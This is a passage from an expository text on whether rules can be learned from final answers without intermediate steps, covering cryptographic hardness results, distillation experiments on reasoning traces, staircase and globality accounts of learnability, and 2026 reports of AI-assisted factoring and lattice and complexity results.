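Steps can also be missing because an observer looks only before and after a process. Someone who presses a button sees the light come on, but doesn't see the current start to flow or the wire heat up. Michael (2007), in *On the Learnability of Causal Domains*, asked whether an agent can learn the laws of its environment from such observations.

In Michael's model, the state of the environment is a list of yes/no properties, and each law has the form "these conditions cause this effect". One law's effect can trigger another law, and the agent sees the state again only after all changes have stopped. The agent has to predict the outcome for new starting states, and it may represent what it has learned in any form.

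Such laws can simulate any circuit. Each wire gets two properties, one for carrying a 1 and one for carrying a 0, and each gate becomes a few laws. Once the last gate has produced its output, further laws switch on all the other properties, which erases the intermediate results. The final state differs between runs in only one property, which holds the circuit's output. Predicting the final state is therefore as hard as learning the circuit from input-output pairs.

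If factoring Blum integers is infeasible, no efficient agent can tell a real final state from a made-up one noticeably better than by guessing. This is true even if every law has at most two conditions and the number of hidden steps is only logarithmic in the number of properties. Under a stronger assumption about factoring, the result holds even with a fixed number of hidden steps, though the laws may then need more conditions.

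The result also holds if the agent can run experiments in which it sets part of the starting state. Michael did not let it set the whole state, reasoning that an agent with that much control would presumably already know the laws. In this construction, full control would let the agent start the process halfway through and learn about the hidden steps. Michael also stressed that these are worst-case results and that real environments may be easier to learn.

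### Writing as a record of conclusions

Human writing leaves out many steps too. A published proof usually omits the failed attempts, and a news report may state a conclusion without the checking that led to it. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process. A language model trained to predict the next sentence is in a similar position to Michael's agent, which sees one state and a later one but not what happened in between.

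The comparison is not exact. Textbooks and forum posts often show some of their working, and authors don't systematically erase everything that could reveal their method, whereas the laws in Michael's proof do. But text does combine the difficulties described above. Its many authors reason differently and tend to write about different subjects, and a passage rarely identifies the method behind it.

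### Training on answers or on full traces

Researchers can measure how much missing steps matter through distillation, in which a student model learns from the output of a stronger teacher. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct solutions from a large Qwen model. They trained students on the full traces, on the answers alone, and on shortened traces that two other models had written from the originals. The table gives the percentage of test questions that students with 0.8, 8 and 9 billion parameters answered correctly when training changed only a small set of added weights.

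| Training data | Qwen 0.8B | Llama 8B | Qwen 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 39.0 | 59.0 | 78.1 |
| Traces shortened to about 9% | 50.0 | 62.1 | 81.5 |
| Traces shortened to about 14% | 50.6 | 62.0 | 83.0 |
| Full traces | 52.8 | 65.7 | 86.2 |

For the smallest student, a summary less than a tenth as long as the trace provides most of the benefit. The choice of steps also matters. When Griot and colleagues truncated the original traces to the length of the shortest summaries, the smallest student and the Llama student did substantially worse than with the summaries. The larger students did about as well with either.

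About 60% of the solutions are for medical exam questions, which probably depend more on knowledge than on long calculations. The gap is much wider in mathematics. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 74.9% of the GSM8K school problems after training on full traces and 6.1% after training on answers alone. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 44.2% and 10.4%, respectively.

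These gaps don't measure learning alone, because a student trained only on answers also learns to answer immediately and so loses the extra computation that written steps allow. Training can also fail in more basic ways. When Griot and colleagues updated all the weights of the smallest student on answers alone, its score fell to 0.1% because it almost never stopped writing before the length limit.

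Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, trained student models on outputs from one teacher, with its reasoning mode either on or off. Students with 14 billion parameters scored 53.6% on open-ended mathematics after training on the ordinary replies and 74.7% after training on the reasoning. The ordinary replies can contain some steps, so this comparison probably understates what a full trace adds.

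But more steps were not always better. After training on mathematical data, the smallest students, with half a billion parameters, scored 9.2% with reasoning and 14.5% without. Reasoning traces are also 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary replies. With the same training compute, a larger student trained on ordinary replies usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on traces.

### Inferring the unwritten thoughts

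A model can try to reconstruct reasoning that a text omits. Suppose a text states that two consecutive squares differ by 35 and that the larger is 324. The missing reasoning is that $(n+1)^2 - n^2 = 2n+1$, so $n = 17$ and the larger square is $18^2$.

Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write such thoughts for passages in a collection of mathematical web pages, then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the passages and thoughts together. Every method in the table trained for 8 billion tokens, and all except the one with new text started from the same 480 million tokens of web pages.

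| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of new pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Training with the inferred thoughts helped more than training on sixteen times as much original text. Some of the gain must come from GPT-4o-mini, which is much stronger than TinyLlama and can add its own knowledge to the thoughts. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, and they helped less.

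Ruan and colleagues also tested whether a model can improve by writing the thoughts itself. It first learned how from a smaller set of examples by GPT-4o-mini. For each new passage $X$, it then proposed four possible thoughts and chose one at random, with a probability proportional to the weight

$$w(Z) = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}.$$

A thought $Z$ gets a high weight if it is plausible in advance and makes the passage $X$ easy to predict. Dividing by $q(Z \mid X)$, the probability that the model proposes $Z$ after reading the passage, corrects for the model proposing some thoughts more often than others. A new model trained on the chosen thoughts then generated thoughts for the next round. Scores on MATH rose for at least three rounds.

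The method needs no answer key because it judges a thought by whether the thought makes the text more predictable. But it can work only if the model sometimes proposes a thought that passes this test, and no efficient model could do that for a list of inputs and outputs of a pseudorandom function.

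## Do the hardness results apply to ordinary tasks?

Few people need to learn a pseudorandom function. Such functions are designed so that no efficient observer can find any regularity in them, and hardly any other tasks are designed that way. Addition, translation and medical diagnosis are full of regularities, and people learn all three. Servedio introduces PAC learning with a child who learns from a picture book which animals are dogs, and notes that common experience shows that such learning is possible.

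The hardness results may not apply to ordinary tasks, which is a serious objection to reading much into them. The proofs for the class of all small circuits use only the ciphers in that class, so they give no reason to think that its other members are hard to learn. The proofs for simpler classes, such as formulas and automata, use inputs that nobody meets outside a proof, such as ciphertexts with long lists of squares. Worst-case theory has been a poor guide elsewhere too. Deciding whether a logical formula has a solution is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables, because the ones that come up in chip design are seldom hard. Qiu and colleagues also trained transformers to multiply five-digit numbers from answers alone, although no theorem had guaranteed that this would work.

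### What a hardness theorem rules out

A hardness theorem states only that every efficient algorithm fails on at least one target in the class under at least one distribution of inputs. Different algorithms may fail on different targets, and each may succeed on nearly all the others.

Hardness theorems cannot apply to a single function such as multiplication, because a learner with that function built in needs no examples. They apply only to classes of tasks, and nobody knows how to define the class of tasks that people care about.

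Suppose a learner tries a method for conjunctions, then one for linear thresholds, then Gaussian elimination for parities, and keeps whichever hypothesis does best on fresh examples. Its running time is roughly the sum of the three running times, and it learns every target in all three classes. If one-way functions exist, even a learner that combines a hundred more methods can't learn all small circuits, but it may miss only functions that nobody wants to learn.

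The theorems rule out a general guarantee for learning from answers alone, so a correct claim that such learning works has to include some condition on the targets or on what the learner already knows.

Some of the theorems also go beyond the worst case. A learner fails on pseudorandom functions for almost every key, and Dachman-Soled and colleagues likewise measure a learner's success on a randomly chosen member of their class. But both results concern families designed to be hard, so they don't show that a typical task is hard.

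### Do natural inputs help?

Natural inputs don't make a pseudorandom function easier to learn. By definition, its outputs look random even to an observer who chooses the inputs. If a learner could predict the function's labels for photographs, an observer could query the function on photographs and use the learner to tell it from a random one. The same argument works for any source of inputs that is easy to sample and rarely repeats an input.

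For other classes, hardness depends heavily on how the inputs are distributed. Under suitable assumptions, several simple classes remain hard to learn even when the inputs are uniformly random bits, the neutral choice. As Dachman-Soled and colleagues recount, Kharitonov first showed this for circuits of logarithmic depth, assuming that certain subset-sum problems (finding numbers on a list that add up to a given total) are hard on average. Kharitonov's later result for constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates assumes that factoring Blum integers of $n$ bits takes time $2^{n^\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. This is a stronger assumption than the one for threshold circuits of depth 5, which is only that factoring takes more than polynomial time.

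But uniform inputs make many other classes easier to learn, especially if the target is monotone. The table gives the fastest methods that Dachman-Soled and colleagues listed in 2009 for learning from uniformly random examples to a fixed accuracy.

| Class on $n$ input bits | Any target | Monotone targets |
|---|---|---|
| Functions of $k$ unknown bits | $n^{0.704k}$ | polynomial for $k$ up to about $\log^2 n$ |
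| Decision trees of polynomial size | $n^{O(\log n)}$ | polynomial |
| DNF with $s$ terms | $n^{O(\log s)}$ | polynomial for $s$ up to $2^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$ |

Monotone targets are plausible in practice. For example, an additional symptom often makes a diagnosis more likely and never less likely. Some monotone circuits are still hard to learn on uniform inputs. Dachman-Soled and colleagues showed that these include circuits of logarithmic depth if Blum integers are hard to factor.

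Uniform bits are also unlike most real data, where some values are much more common than others. An imbalance can help the learner. Take the parity $y$ of 16 secret bits out of 32, with each bit written as $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose each bit is independently $+1$ with probability 95%, which gives it an average of 0.9. For a secret bit $x_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_i] - \mathbb{E}[y]\,\mathbb{E}[x_i] = 0.9^{15} - 0.9^{17} \approx 0.039,$$

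while for every other bit the difference is zero. About 5,000 examples are enough to pick out the secret bits one at a time. This parity is infeasible for methods that use averages only when the bits are almost perfectly balanced.

Adam Kalai, Alex Samorodnitsky and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2009 that a similar effect makes DNF formulas learnable. If the input bits are independent and each has a slightly random bias, an efficient algorithm learns DNF formulas from random examples with high probability. But DNF formulas are hard to learn when the inputs may have any distribution, under the assumptions about random formulas and local generators.

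### Staircases

If ordinary tasks are learnable from final answers, they must have some property that lets a learner make progress before it has learned the whole rule. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adsera and Theodor Misiakiewicz gave one account of this in 2022, when they studied which functions of a few unknown input bits a two-layer network can learn quickly.

Let the input be 100 balanced bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and compare two targets:

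$$f = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g = x_1x_2x_3.$$

The learner doesn't know which three bits matter. The table gives the values of both targets when $x_1$ is $+1$. When $x_1$ is $-1$, all of these values change sign.

| $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | 3 | 1 |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | 1 | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | 1 | 1 |

The average of $f$ is 1 when $x_1$ is $+1$ and $-1$ when it is $-1$, so a learner can identify $x_1$ among the 100 bits by its correlation with $f$. It can then multiply $x_1$ by each of the other 99 bits and find that $x_1x_2$ is correlated with $f$. It finds $x_3$ among the remaining 98 bits in the same way, after testing at most 297 candidates in all. The average of $g$, however, is zero even when the values of any two secret bits are fixed, so a learner that relies on such correlations has to search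 the 161,700 possible triples. With ten secret bits instead of three, there are 955 candidates for $f$ and about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ for $g$.

Gradient descent can follow the same route without anyone programming the search. At first, the weights on $x_1$ get a clear signal and grow. Once a hidden unit responds to $x_1$, the effect of changing its weight on $x_2$ depends on the product $x_1x_2$, which is correlated with $f$. Gradient descent then increases that weight, and later the weight on $x_3$ in the same way.

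Computing $g$ one factor at a time produces the trace $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$. The target $f$ is the sum of these three products, so its outputs contain evidence about every step, while a learner trained on the outputs of $g$ sees only the last product.

A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz studied targets that depend on a fixed number of the $d$ input bits. They proved that a two-layer network can learn such a target in a single pass over a number of examples proportional to $d$ only if the target has this property. The property is also sufficient for almost every choice of the terms' coefficients. Their proof covers very wide networks that are scaled and trained in a particular way.

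In 2023, they extended this to targets with larger jumps. The leap of a target is the largest number of new bits that any one term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for $f$, 2 for $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ and 3 for $g$. They conjectured that the number of training steps grows roughly like $d^{\max(L,2)}$ for leap $L$, and proved a version of this for some targets on normally distributed inputs. With 100 bits, and ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 steps for $f$ and a million for $g$.

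The leap measures difficulty for a certain kind of training, and other methods may do better. Gaussian elimination, for example, learns $g$ from a little over 100 examples. Nirmit Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Nathan Srebro showed in 2024 that, for some targets, gradient queries need far fewer steps with the absolute error than with the squared error. Changing the error measure doesn't help with $g$, because its values are just $+1$ and $-1$ and contain no further information to exploit.

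Multi-digit multiplication partly resembles a staircase, since the last digits of a product depend on only a few input digits, and Bai and colleagues' network learned those last digits early. The analogy is loose, because the theorems are about sums of products of a few random bits.

### Tasks with no first clue

A staircase must start with a small part of the input that already gives some information about the answer. In 2024, Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed the globality degree to measure how large that part has to be. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, gives noticeable information about the answer. They argued that ordinary transformers can't learn a task efficiently from final answers if this number grows with the size of the input.

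In one task, the input is a shuffled list of links between 20 points, which form either one loop of 20 or two loops of 10. The learner has to decide whether two given points are connected. The points are either on opposite sides of the single loop or on different loops. Any nine links show only stretches of path, which are equally likely in both cases, so nine or fewer links give the learner no information about the answer. Yet anyone can answer the question by starting at one of the two points and following the links.

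Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proved that gradient descent on noisy averages fails even at weak learning on a related task with three loops. The result holds for typical inputs, and the task contains no cipher. The barrier remained when the transformer could write before answering but had no guidance on what to write. Training it on written steps that followed the links removed the barrier, because each step depends on only a few tokens.

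Easy problems can also provide the missing clue. They did in the chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, where the answer depends on only a few links if the start is near the end of the chain. So how hard a rule is to learn from final answers can depend on which problems the training set contains.

These accounts explain how an ordinary task can be much easier or much harder than its length suggests, but the cryptographic results still hold. If a learner could quickly find a low-order term or a small set of informative tokens in a pseudorandom function, it could efficiently distinguish the function from a random one, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out.

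### Factoring records and the growth of difficulty

The cryptographic theorems also depend on unproved assumptions, several of which AI systems helped to attack in 2026. These assumptions require the time needed to break a key to grow faster than any polynomial in the key's length. Someone who protects bank transfers cares about keys of a fixed length, so an attack can matter for bank security but not for the theorems, or vice versa.

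On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit RSA challenge number with the help of the AI model Claude, and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs), and the run used about 30 GPU-years of computation over ten days, equivalent to running roughly 1,100 GPUs at once. The previous record, 862 bits, was 16 days old.

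The software uses the number field sieve, the fastest method known for large numbers on an ordinary computer. Its running time for a number $N$ is about

$$\exp\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

The table applies this formula to longer keys. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, gives the same ratio for 2,048 bits.

| Bits | Work compared with 896 bits | GPU-years at the same rate |
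|---|---|---|
| 896 | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 | 30 | 900 |
| 2,048 | $3.5 \times 10^{10}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 4,096 | $3 \times 10^{22}$ | $9 \times 10^{23}$ |

Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work by about a billion, and the next doubling multiplies it by more than 800 billion. If an algorithm took time proportional to the cube of the length, each doubling would multiply the work by eight. A faster implementation lowers every entry in the last column without changing this pattern. The record is a good reason to stop using 1,024-bit keys, but it isn't evidence against the assumption behind Kearns and Valiant's theorems.

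Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm factors integers in polynomial time. A learner with a large enough quantum computer could factor $N$, which is part of every example, work out the decryption exponent, and so learn the RSA-based targets. Such machines don't exist yet, and *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number that quantum hardware has factored with Shor's method. Even if they did exist, the theorems would still hold for learners on ordinary computers, as long as factoring remained hard for those computers.

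### Weaknesses that remain secret

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems or publish their methods, but they said the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

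Outside experts have tried to work out what is affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the wording of a US government advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might be fine for now. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the Financial Times as reporting that RSA is unaffected. But Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the matter, advised people to replace both RSA and elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). That advice may only reflect the need to prepare for quantum computers.

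None of the main theorems about learning relies on elliptic curves, and even an efficient method for factoring would undermine only part of the theory. DNF formulas are hard to learn under the assumptions about random $k$-SAT and local generators. Every DNF formula is both a Boolean formula and a constant-depth threshold circuit, so those two classes would remain hard to learn. Automata would also remain hard, because a learner for automata yields one for formulas. For uniformly random inputs, Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen built pseudorandom functions from lattice problems in 2012. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute some of these functions, so they would remain hard to learn even from such inputs if those problems are hard.

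The general results assume even less. The tree functions of Goldreich and colleagues require only that some one-way function exists, so breaking one candidate function still leaves all the others. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on versions of the cipher AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Neither attack affects any system in use or casts much doubt on one-way functions in general.

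### Lattices and logical formulas

Unlike the factoring record, two other results from late 2026 change what theorists can assume about how the difficulty of breaking a key grows with its length, though they are useless against keys of the size used in practice.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes a quantum algorithm for certain module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption faster. For a fixed number of components of size $n$, the algorithm takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the attack needs extremely large $n$, while the standards fix $n$ at 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG estimates that attacking the smallest standard keys would take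 far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations.

The lattice-based theorems of Klivans and Sherstov, Tiegel, and Vardi use lattices without this structure. Anthropic found no better classical or quantum attack on these unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence that they are secure. But Tiegel and Vardi assume that attacks take exponential or nearly exponential time, so an attack could be fast enough to undermine their theorems and still be too slow to break encryption in practice.

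This has already happened to a theorem about learning. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving logical formulas with $n$ variables takes time exponential in $n$. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store. But Cavalar and colleagues had assumed the hypothesis in their proof, published three months earlier, that monotone formulas are hard to learn. Their conclusion may still be true, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe it. The assumptions about random $k$-SAT and local generators are unaffected, because they rule out only polynomial-time algorithms and the new one is slower than that.
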